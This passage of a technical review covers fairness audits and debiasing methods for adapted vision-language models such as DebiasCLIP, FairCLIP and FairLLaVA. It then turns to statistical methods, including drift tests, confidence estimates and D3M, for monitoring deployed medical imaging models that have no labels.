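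The training data partly explains this. In LAION-400M, a public dataset of the same family, Hamidieh and colleagues selected captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of captions with "nurse" and male in 74% of those with "CEO".

### An audit of a prompt-adapted model

DebiasCLIP is a prompt-adapted model, and audits of such models are rare. Berg and colleagues use text prompt learning, placing two learned vectors before the words of each query. A small network, the adversary, predicts the gender of the person in an image from the image's similarity scores for ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person". Training adjusts the two vectors to make these predictions less accurate. Berg and colleagues can also train the vectors to match ordinary images with their captions, to preserve the model's general ability.

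Bias was measured with MaxSkew, the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 images and its fair share. Without the caption training, the prompt reduced MaxSkew for gender from 0.233 to 0.073. It also reduced MaxSkew for race by about 40%, although it was trained only on gender labels. However, accuracy in finding the right image for a caption fell sharply, from 85.9% to 64.2%. With the caption training, that accuracy rose to 88.5%, but MaxSkew for gender fell only to 0.113.

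Hamidieh and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that debiasing for gender can increase racial bias. For example, they found that "terrorist" became even more strongly associated with Middle Eastern men. But the models they compared have different encoders, ViT-B/32 in the original CLIP and ViT-B/16 in DebiasCLIP. In Berg and colleagues' tests, these two encoders differed in gender bias before any debiasing, with MaxSkew of 0.185 and 0.233. Some of the difference in racial bias may therefore come from the encoder instead of the prompt.

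The good result for gender also needs testing on new faces, because Hamidieh and colleagues retrieved images from FairFace's training set, which Berg and colleagues had used to train their prompts. Ali and colleagues tested the released prompt model on a different collection, Flickr30k, and it was the only debiasing method in their comparison that did not reduce the gender gap in image search. They suggest that the model's training may have put too much weight on preserving accuracy.

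A better audit would run the same ViT-B/16 with and without the learned prompt, on faces not used in training. Until someone does this, So-B-IT gives good reason to check for racial bias after debiasing for gender, but it doesn't show that the prompt made racial bias worse.

### Does the language of the query matter?

So-B-IT uses English words. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited three versions of CLIP adapted to other languages. M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP keep the image encoder and replace the text encoder with a multilingual one. CAPIVARA-CLIP adapts a multilingual version of OpenCLIP with LoRA. The team wrote prompts in ten languages about crime, warmth ("trustworthy") and power ("confident"), using an OpenAI model to translate. They applied the prompts to 10,954 FairFace portraits, balanced by race and gender, and to 4,934 portraits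 from PATA, another face dataset.

Their measure divides the difference between two groups' association scores by the smaller score:

skew = |p_A − p_B| / min(p_A, p_B).

Scores of 0.40 and 0.60 give a skew of 0.5, while scores of 0.01 and 0.05 give a skew of 4, even though they are much closer together. Very large skews, such as the 17.27 that NLLB-CLIP gets for race and crime in Finnish, therefore need caution.

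The tables in Al Sahili and colleagues' paper do not support its conclusion that every multilingual model has stronger gender bias than its English-only baseline. On FairFace, CAPIVARA-CLIP has a higher gender skew for crime in English than the English OpenCLIP, 1.00 against 0.45. On PATA, however, OpenCLIP scores higher, at 1.86, while CAPIVARA-CLIP scores 0.24 in one table and 0.92 in another. For NLLB-CLIP, the text gives a gender skew for crime of 2.58 on English prompts, but both tables give 0.07 and list 2.58 under other headings.

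They also conclude that languages with grammatical gender increase bias. But for gender and crime on FairFace, CAPIVARA-CLIP scores 1.05 in Spanish and 0.17 in French, which both have grammatical gender, and 1.08 in Turkish, which has none.

The variation between languages is more convincing than either conclusion. CAPIVARA-CLIP's scores on this test range from 0.09 in Finnish to 1.22 in Xhosa, so an audit in English would be a poor guide to its behaviour in other languages. Some of the variation may come from translation errors, which Al Sahili and colleagues consider a greater risk for languages with little text online. An auditor should have fluent speakers check the prompts before attributing a difference to the model.

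## Does adaptation reduce bias or add to it?

Adaptation can reduce one bias and add to another, even in the same model. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP on eye scans and tested how well it detected glaucoma. The gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups shrank from 6.7 to 3.8 points, but the gap between language groups grew from 6.5 to 12.3 points.

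The bias in an adapted model may come from its backbone or from the images used to adapt it. A correction can also introduce bias by helping one group while harming another.

### Bias inherited from the backbone

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple model to explain how a bias can outlast fine-tuning. Take a linear classifier with weights w that has learned from a large dataset to rely on some feature v. A developer then fine-tunes it on a small target dataset. For a target image x with label y, the gradient of the loss is

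∇ℓ = (σ(wᵀx) − y)x,

where σ converts the score wᵀx into a probability. The gradient always points along x, so fine-tuning can change w only in directions that the target images span. If v is at right angles to all of them, the classifier relies on v exactly as much as before. Removing every trace of the bias from the target images therefore doesn't help, because training then has nothing to correct.

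Salman and colleagues tested this on real networks by planting a bias. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, trained a ResNet-18 on the result and adapted it to datasets without squares. Adding the square to test images still caused errors, especially when they had frozen the backbone and trained only the output layer. They then added squares equally often to every class in the target dataset, so that the square was not associated with any class. This removed the bias when they trained every layer, but not when they froze the backbone.

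Prompt methods also freeze the backbone. A prompt added to the pixels or tokens can change the features that reach the output layer, so prompting may do better than training an output layer alone, but the developer would have to test that.

The same thing happened with faces. The team trained a backbone to judge age on photographs from CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, in which 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. They then adapted it to 10,000 photographs with equal numbers of old and young men and women. The adapted model still tended to judge men as older, even after full fine-tuning.

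Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women and three others to recognise attributes such as hats. They then fine-tuned all four to recognise 11 other attributes in CelebA, using 1,024 images for each, and compared false-positive rates for women and men. The gender-trained backbone led to more bias than the others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes. Enough fine-tuning data removed this difference, with earrings needing about 512 images and bags under the eyes about 4,096.

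Changing the mix of fine-tuning images also helped. In one example, Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among people with a given attribute from 20% to 30%. This cut the bias almost in half and kept the accuracy gained from pretraining.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues saw more persistent bias because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square results but not the face results, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. A better explanation may be that balancing the data is sometimes not enough. Wang and Russakovsky adjust the data to counteract the backbone's bias, even if the resulting mix no longer resembles the test images.

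### Bias that appears during adaptation

A small adaptation set can itself create a performance gap between groups. In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ViT-Base on PAPILA, a medical dataset, until it made no errors on the training images. The model was therefore perfectly fair on those images. The gap appeared only on new images, because what the model had learned generalised less well to one group than to another.

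Many bias corrections may fail because a penalty on differences in training error has no effect once the training error is zero for everyone. Dutt and colleagues cite an earlier medical benchmark in which no existing correction was significantly fairer than ordinary training when both were tuned equally carefully.

FairTune instead searches for the best parts of the network to train. It divides each of a ViT's 12 layers into three parts, which gives 36 parts to train or freeze and about 69 billion combinations. The search proposes a combination ω, fine-tunes those parts in the usual way, and scores the result by the loss for the worst-served group on separate validation images:

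ω* = argmin_ω max_s L(D_val,s; θ₀ + ω ⊙ Δφ*),

where D_val,s is the validation data for group s, θ₀ the backbone's weights and Δφ* the change learned in training. The symbol ⊙ means that only the chosen parts receive the change. Dutt and colleagues report fairer results than full fine-tuning on several medical datasets. But the search covers only weights that the backbone already has, so it can't choose a prompt. Trying many combinations on small validation groups also makes a lucky winner more likely, so the final score has to come from a separate test set.

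Most corrections also require a group label for each person. Where labels are missing, *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) uses CLIP, GPT-4o or LLaVA-NeXT to predict the group from the photograph. Training then samples more often from groups with a higher loss. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the true groups was between 0.92 and 0.96 for gender on CelebA, but between 0.51 and 0.71 for race on UTKFace, another face dataset.

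Wrong guesses about gender may do little harm in training. An uncorrected hair-colour classifier did worst on blond men, but its average loss was 1.23 on those the image-text models labelled as men and close to zero on those they labelled as women. The guesses therefore identified the photographs that needed more attention. They would be less suitable for an audit, because some people would be counted in the wrong group.

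### Does the adaptation method matter?

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair than full fine-tuning. PEFT could be less fair because a model with few adjustable parameters might fit the majority and neglect smaller groups. The researchers fine-tuned two backbones, ViT-Base and the stronger Swin-v2-Large, to classify gender and age on UTKFace, and compared results by race over five runs.

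On ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at judging the age of Black people, the worst-served group, and had a larger equalized odds difference for gender. Both disadvantages disappeared on Swin-v2-Large. Changing LoRA's rank, and so its number of trained parameters, made little difference to fairness, which counts against the idea that training too few parameters makes a model unfair. The gender result on ViT-Base also depended on the measure, since LoRA looked about as fair as full fine-tuning by demographic parity.

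The dataset may affect bias more than the method does. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 pretrained models on 17 medical datasets, measuring disparities mainly between sexes. Its methods included zero-shot prompts, linear probes and PEFT. The choice of method affected the balance between accuracy and fairness, but the disparities on any one dataset were consistent across models. Replacing the backbone is therefore unlikely to fix a gap that comes from the images or labels. Existing bias corrections also had little effect when combined with PEFT.

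Jin and colleagues also tested segmentation models with fixed prompts, such as a point at the centre of the target, several random points or a box around the target. Their software can compute these prompts from the target's correct outline. An audit for a hospital should use the points and boxes that its staff draw, which may be less accurate for some patients than for others.

### FairCLIP and its reproduction

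FairCLIP shows how hard it can be to establish that a correction works. Luo and colleagues proposed it in 2024 together with Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes, which GPT-4 summarised. The dataset also gives each patient's race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language. FairCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on the scans and notes with an added penalty:

L = L_CLIP + λ Σ_a d(D, D_a).

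Here D is the distribution of similarity scores between scans and their notes, and D_a is the same distribution for group a. The Sinkhorn distance d measures roughly how much the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The hope is that if scans match their notes equally well in every group, diagnoses will be equally accurate too.

Bakker and colleagues first checked whether ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, reduces bias. They trained linear probes to detect glaucoma using CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model, before and after fine-tuning, with three runs of each. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest average AUC of any group, in percentage points:

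| Patients grouped by | CLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned | BLIP-2 | BLIP-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Gender | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Ethnicity | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Language | 6.5 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 10.8 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in three of the eight comparisons and widened it in five. Bakker and colleagues see only weak evidence that fine-tuning CLIP reduces bias, partly because results varied so much between runs. For race, CLIP's equity-scaled AUC rose from 71.4% to 75.7%, but the fine-tuned score had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across three runs. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so fine-tuning may instead have lowered the score.

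The true uncertainty is larger still, because every run used the same test patients. About 97% of the patients in the dataset prefer English, which leaves roughly 54 of the 2,000 test patients for all other languages. The clearest change in the results is a drop in AUC of about eight points, in both CLIP and BLIP-2, for patients who prefer neither English nor Spanish. These two results don't independently confirm each other, because they come from the same few patients.

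Adding FairCLIP's penalty did not help. In a test that used text prompts instead of a linear probe, ordinary fine-tuning had an AUC of 70.1%. The four versions of FairCLIP, each trained to be fair on one attribute, had AUCs between 64.2% and 66.3%. Each also had a lower equity-scaled AUC than ordinary fine-tuning on the attribute it was trained to be fair on.

The version trained for language had an AUC of 50.9% for Spanish speakers, hardly better than guessing, compared with 62.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet its equalized odds difference across languages improved from 17.4 to 9.3 points. The penalty also made the similarity scores more alike, as Luo and colleagues intended, reducing the Sinkhorn distance for Spanish speakers from about 28,900 to 264, but this did not make the diagnoses better.

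The original code may have caused some of the problem. Bakker and colleagues found that it computed the similarity scores differently from the published description and chose the best model using the test set, which can inflate results. In their corrected version, the model trained for gender had about the same AUC as ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0%, but the one trained for race reached only 59.5%.

### Projecting out a group direction

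A different kind of correction removes information about a group directly from the embeddings. For gender, a developer can encode "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. The developer then removes that direction from the text embedding w of each class:

w′ = w − (vᵀw)v.

The new vector is at right angles to v, so moving an image's embedding along v no longer changes its unscaled similarity to the class. Chuang and colleagues apply this to text embeddings, but it works the same way on an image embedding z, giving z′ = z − (vᵀz)v.

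Projecting both embeddings adds almost nothing to projecting one, because

w′ᵀz = wᵀz′ = w′ᵀz′.

The only differences come from rescaling the vectors to length 1 before comparing them. Correcting images and text jointly is therefore worthwhile only if the correction does more than remove the same direction from both.

The choice of which direction to remove needs care. *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) stacks the embeddings of the group descriptions and finds their main directions with singular value decomposition. But descriptions of a man and a woman are nearly the same sentence. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first direction accounts for 95% of the sum of squared singular values and represents what the sentences share. Removing only that direction would leave the difference between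 men and women in place, while removing both directions would take out gender along with the shared content, which may be useful for the task.

### Debiasing with prompts and adapters

Berg and colleagues also worked on the text side, training a prompt against an adversary. In their tests, the prompt reduced gender skew most when they let image-text accuracy fall sharply. Chen and colleagues instead put prompts inside CLIP's image encoder, where the prompts can change the image embedding.

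The method is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their images. Each participant trains prompts in every layer of the encoder and projects out the group directions. Training adds a penalty whenever an image's embedding remains too similar to a description of a group. A central server then averages the prompts, weighting each participant's by accuracy × (1 − bias).

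They tested the method on 5,000 balanced face photographs. The figures for detecting smiles in CelebA compare men and women:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before adaptation | 84.8% | 0.211 |
| Ordinary federated training | 90.3% | 0.037 |
| Full method | 91.5% | 0.023 |
| Full method without prompts | 90.2% | 0.034 |
| Full method without projection | 90.8% | 0.029 |

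Accuracy did not fall, but most of the reduction in bias came from ordinary training. The prompts and the projection each seem to help a little, though their effects are about as large as the full method's standard deviation of 0.010. The baseline is also uncertain, since another table in the paper lists an accuracy of only 60.5% for ordinary training on the same task, with data spread almost evenly among participants.

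Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, use LoRA to reduce bias in a model that writes reports on medical images. The image encoder and the language model's own weights stay frozen, while training adjusts the LoRA modules and a projector that connects the two. Each training step has two parts. First, a small classifier φ learns to predict a patient's age group, gender and race from the language model's hidden state h. Then φ stays fixed, and training changes the LoRA modules and the projector to reduce

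E[log φ(a | h(x))] − E[log φ(a | h(x′))],

where a is the patient's group, x the patient's own image and x′ someone else's. The quantity is large when the patient's own image reveals the group better than another image does. At zero, φ does no better with the right image than with a random one.

Correcting for one attribute can make another worse. Bhosale and colleagues compared chest X-ray reports using RadGraph-F1, which scores how well the findings in a report match those in a radiologist's. To isolate each attribute, they held the others fixed, for example by comparing age groups among patients of the same race and gender. The table shows the remaining gaps in points:

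| Model | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, a medical model without the correction | 3.59 | 10.38 | 1.17 |
| FairLLaVA, corrected for race | 2.98 | 9.06 | 1.41 |
| FairLLaVA, corrected for age | 4.12 | 8.17 | 1.61 |
| FairLLaVA, corrected for gender | 2.89 | 9.29 | 1.18 |
| FairLLaVA, corrected for all three | 3.26 | 7.33 | 1.08 |

Correcting for age narrowed the age gap but left the race and gender gaps wider than LLaVA-Rad's. Correcting for gender alone did not narrow the gender gap. Only the joint correction narrowed all three, so developers should report gaps for every attribute they can, including those they did not try to correct for.

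The headline scores make the improvement look larger than it is. Bhosale and colleagues divide a model's overall score by one plus the gap, with both in percentage points, so a gap of one point halves the result. FairLLaVA scores 19.4 for gender on this scale, with an overall RadGraph-F1 of about 28.5%. A model with an overall score of 20% and no gap would score 20, so a worse model can rank higher, as with equity-scaled AUC.

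On PadChest, another set of chest X-rays, FairLLaVA lost no accuracy. Its overall score on GREEN, a measure of clinically important errors, was 40.0%, compared with 39.8% for LLaVA-Rad. But the age gap on GREEN, back-calculated from the scaled scores, fell only from about 31.6 to 30.5 points.

### Do corrections work equally well on every dataset?

A correction that does well on one dataset may do badly on the next. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Mitigator*, ran 12 methods on three datasets with planted or exaggerated biases. In CelebA, hair colour goes with gender. In Waterbirds, the type of bird goes with the background. UrbanCars has two biases at once, because the type of car goes with both the background and a nearby object. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the methods:

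| Method and approach | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Independent: separate output layer for each group | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd: supplies the biased feature during training, so the network need not learn it | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| MAVias: uses other models to find possible biases | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| EnD: separates images that share a bias and groups those that share a class | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
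| Debian: trains a second network to find biased examples | 49.2% | 94.7% | 49.0% |
| GroupDRO: minimises the loss of the worst group | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

Debian came second of the 12 methods on Waterbirds and tenth on CelebA. Domain Independent came first on UrbanCars and eighth on Waterbirds. Overall, the rankings on CelebA and UrbanCars are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, but each has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the ranking on Waterbirds. One reason is that ten methods scored between 91% and 96% on Waterbirds, so small differences decided their order.

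These figures come from fully trained ResNets, not from prompt-adapted models. Sarridis and colleagues also used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, so a poor result such as GroupDRO's may reflect unsuitable settings. A developer choosing a correction should compare several on the actual task, tune them equally and include ordinary training as a baseline.

### Can a small prompt remove a bias from a frozen backbone?

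A prompt cannot remove bias from the backbone, because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the bias returns if the prompt is deleted. The prompted system may still be free of the bias, depending on where the prompt acts.

A text prompt leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so any classifier that could use them to tell men from women still can. The prompt can only make the chosen queries less sensitive to gender, so it masks the bias. VP and VPT change the image embeddings, so they could in principle remove the gender information.

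To check whether group information has been removed, an auditor can train a new classifier to predict people's groups from the adapted embeddings and test it on people whose images were not used in the correction. Accuracy near chance would be good evidence of removal. The auditor should also try nonlinear classifiers, because projection removes only one direction and gender may still be predictable from a combination of others. Reusing the adversary or classifier from training is not enough, because the model may have learned embeddings that defeat only that one. Retesting the words that defined the projection is also not enough, because the projection guarantees a good result on them.

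Auditors can also test whether the bias comes back by keeping the debiased embeddings and training a new output layer, or writing new queries, for a task that was not used in the correction. If the old association quickly reappears, the correction only masked it.

The auditor should also check whether the system's answers still depend on the group. Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow square to images and changing nothing else. Nobody can change only a patient's race in an X-ray, so Bhosale and colleagues matched patients from different groups who had the same findings and similar images. Between matched patients of different races, the gap in RadGraph-F1 was 13.7 points for LLaVA-Rad and 6.7 for FairLLaVA. But the gap in GREEN was 24.5 for LLaVA-Rad and 23.1 for FairLLaVA, which means that much of the dependence on race may remain.

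Masking may be enough for a system with a fixed list of labels if the audit covers all of them. It is not enough if a company later reuses stored embeddings for other searches, because the new queries may bring back the bias. Removing group information also has a drawback in medicine, where group differences can be clinically relevant. Jin and colleagues note, for example, that glaucoma rates differ between men and women. A model that can no longer distinguish them may be less accurate for both.

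## How can a deployed vision model be monitored when its inputs have no labels?

Without labels, an operator can detect that a model's images or predictions have changed, but can only conclude that its accuracy has fallen by making assumptions. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues found in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that a drift test on chest X-rays raised an alarm when COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Ontario, even though the average AUC of the model that read the X-rays barely changed.

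### What an operator can watch

The operator compares recent images with those from a reference period, when labels were available and the model's accuracy was known. The easiest things to compare are the records that come with each image, such as the scanner model, the image size and the patient's age. The operator can also compare the images' embeddings, the share of images the model assigns to each class, and the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class. Errors are the most direct evidence, but the operator can count them only after labels arrive. A biopsy result may take weeks, and paying radiologists to label every image would cancel much of the saving from using software.

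The operator of a prompt-adapted model should record embeddings and confidence with the prompt in place. A new prompt can shift both, so the operator should start a new reference period when the prompt changes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications, including 36 blogs, white papers and other sources outside the formal research literature. It sorts what people monitor into four categories: data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. Performance and drift receive much more attention than responsible use and have more mature tools. Practitioners use drift as a stand-in for accuracy because labels are often missing.

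### Why accuracy needs assumptions

Accuracy is P(f(X) = Y), where X is an image, f the model and Y the correct label. Unlabelled images show how X and f(X) are distributed, but nothing about Y. For any batch, the correct labels could all match the model's predictions, making accuracy 100%, or all differ from them, making it 0%. Every monitoring method would give the same result in both cases. In a less extreme case, doctors at a hospital can adopt a broader definition of a disease, which increases the model's errors without changing the images or predictions.

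With the right assumption, an operator can estimate accuracy. Suppose a model finds 80% of diseased patients, wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and normally flags 12.5% of all patients, because 10% have the disease. One month it flags 35%. If diseased and healthy patients still look the way they did, and only their numbers have changed, the share with the disease, π, must satisfy

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.35,

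so π = 40% and accuracy has fallen from 93.5% to 89%. But if a new scanner is causing false positives and the disease is no more common than before, the model must now be flagging 30% of healthy patients, and its accuracy is 71%. The share of flagged patients cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Testing whether two batches differ

A two-sample test measures how likely two batches are to differ as much as they do by chance. For a single number, such as confidence, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

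D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of images with a value of t or less. If 20% of reference images and 35% of new ones have a confidence of 0.8 or less, D is at least 0.15.

Embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so testers often use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. They apply a nonlinear function φ to each embedding, so that the comparison covers more than simple averages, and measure the distance between the two means:

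MMD² = ‖mean φ(x_ref) − mean φ(x_new)‖².

To decide whether that distance is unusual, they pool the images, split them at random into two batches and measure the distance again, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If b of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

These tests can need many images. Kore and colleagues simulated drift by adding male patients to a batch of chest X-rays. With 4,000 images per batch, the p-value fell below 0.05 once the added men made up 40% of the new batch, but with 500 images it never fell below 0.1. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that longer embeddings increase the number of samples a test requires.

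A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Operators should therefore check the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

Even a large change in the embeddings may have no effect on predictions. If h is an embedding and the output layer computes Wh + b, then adding any δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves every output the same:

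W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

If a model has a 1,024-dimensional embedding and five independent outputs, the embedding can move in 1,019 independent directions without changing any output. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) moved the embeddings of two chest X-ray classifiers in such directions. An MMD test on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The embedding test raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of model and alteration, compared with 52% for the output test. Monitoring embeddings can therefore reveal a new scanner or a preprocessing fault early, but it will also produce more alarms for changes that don't affect the model's outputs.

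### Scoring unfamiliar images

Instead of comparing whole batches, an operator can score how unfamiliar each image is and send the strangest ones to a person. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding z lies from the average embedding μ of a class and allows for how widely embeddings normally vary in each direction:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, so that features unrelated to the classes count for less. Another score is the entropy of the averaged predictions of several separately trained networks, which is high when the networks are unsure or give different answers.

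An image can be familiar and still be hard to classify. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turned scores such as relative Mahalanobis distance and entropy into batch tests with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. One test set was CIFAR-10.1, which contains 2,000 photographs that closely resemble CIFAR-10 but on which many models are slightly less accurate. With 50 images per batch, the distance score raised an alarm for only 4% of batches, while the entropy score did so for 68%. But on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images whose staining differs between hospitals, the distance score detected 89% of batches from a new hospital.

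### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = c) = c.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 labelled images. It has an average confidence of 95% on 600 of them and gets 570 right, which is exactly 95%. On the other 400, its average confidence is 80%, but it gets only 300 right, or 75%. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of images:

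0.6 × |95% − 95%| + 0.4 × |75% − 80%| = 2 percentage points.

For a perfectly calibrated model, average confidence would be an estimate of accuracy. Here it gives 89%, while the true accuracy is 87%.

Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, can correct for this kind of overconfidence. If the model classifies 87% of the labelled images correctly, the developer finds the confidence threshold that 87% of them exceed, say 0.76. After deployment, the operator counts how many new images exceed it. If 790 out of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 79%. The method assumes that the share of images above the threshold will keep matching the share the model gets right, even if some of the images above it are misclassified.

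That assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong. If a new scanner leaves a mark that the model mistakes for disease with 95% confidence, those images all exceed the threshold and the estimate counts them as correct. Calibration on the reference images doesn't prevent this, because confidence may relate to accuracy differently on the new images. In Badea and colleagues' experiment, altering the X-rays increased the calibration error in 38 of 60 cases and reduced it in the other 22.

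Changes in confidence may also predict one kind of harm and not another. Badea and colleagues used the shift in average predicted probabilities to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). They fitted the prediction on nine types of alteration and tested it on the tenth, with a different classifier. Its average error was 0.0068, less than half the 0.0148 from guessing the average rise. But when they used the same signal to predict loss of AUC, the error was 63% larger than from guessing the average loss.

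### Comparing several models

If several models trained for the same task give different answers, at least one must be wrong. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five other models and ran all six on 2,919 CT studies. When all five agreed with the tool, it was wrong in 138 of 1,617 cases, or 8.5%. When at least one disagreed, it was wrong in 454 of 1,302, or 35%.

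This makes disagreement a useful way to choose scans for a second look, and it requires no access to the commercial tool's internals. But all five models shared 138 of the tool's 592 errors, nearly a quarter. These errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Second looks are also less worthwhile when the condition is rare. If 5% of patients have a bleed, rechecking the flagged scans that the tool had called clear would improve accuracy by 0.41% but would raise false alarms on 1.4%.

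### How D3M works

Nguyen and colleagues propose Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which uses disagreement to assess whole batches. It needs only one network because it gets the alternative predictions from that network's last layer.

During training, the developer fits a final layer that outputs a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's official prediction, ȳ, is the class with the highest average probability over that range.

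In the calibration stage, the developer takes a batch of m familiar images that the model was not trained on and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores. The developer then finds the set that differs most from the official predictions:

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ},

where ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction for image i in the k-th set. Repeating this for 1,000 random batches shows how much disagreement is normal. No labels are necessary at this stage.

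During deployment, the operator computes φ for a batch of new images and raises an alarm if φ is among the highest values from calibration, for example the top 10%. The operator doesn't need the original training images, which a hospital may be unable to share.

D3M is meant to ignore harmless shifts because it doesn't measure how different the images look. If a new scanner makes every X-ray darker but all the plausible versions of the last layer still give the same answers, D3M raises no alarm. But these versions share the same features, so D3M also misses the problem if the scanner distorts those features in a way that causes every version to make the same mistake.

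### What D3M guarantees and detects

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, with two classes and an unchanged labelling rule. They call a shift harmful if some classifier that does well on the training distribution disagrees with the model more often on new images than on old ones. If there is no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen rate plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. D3M detects a harmful shift with high probability given enough images, but only if the largest possible disagreement is also higher on the new images. Otherwise, it may detect the shift little more often than it raises false alarms.

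This definition of harm differs from a loss of accuracy. Any real loss of accuracy counts as harmful, because the true labelling rule is itself a classifier that disagrees with the model more than before. To show that harm implies a loss of accuracy, the proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new images. But disagreement can't rise by more than κ, because total variation distance is the most that the probability of any event can change. The condition therefore can't hold once the images have changed, so the theory doesn't rule out alarms when accuracy is unaffected.

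In experiments, D3M detected real losses of accuracy from small batches. The table shows the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%:

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on model outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| MMD with learned features | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
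| Entropy of several networks | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree with the deployed one on each new batch. It does about as well as D3M but needs the training data and much more computation during use. With 200 images per batch, D3M detected 99% of shifted batches on CIFAR-10.1 and all of them on Camelyon17.

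Two choices make D3M's results look better than an operator should expect. Nguyen and colleagues counted only training runs that kept false alarms below 10% on familiar images, a check an operator could also make before deployment. But they also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shift they were testing, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts comes from hospital records, because accuracy falls on both image datasets. A model used these records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. The image experiments used convolutional networks, including a frozen ResNet-34 with a newly trained last layer for Camelyon17. D3M still needs testing on prompt-adapted vision transformers.

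### How many false alarms to expect

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, produces about 365 × 0.05 = 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in any 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing may start to ignore them.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Statistical process control, which factories use to monitor production, sets limits around a measurement's normal range. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes its use for tracking unexpected changes in medical AI. If the limits are three standard deviations from the mean, a normally distributed daily measurement falls outside them by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

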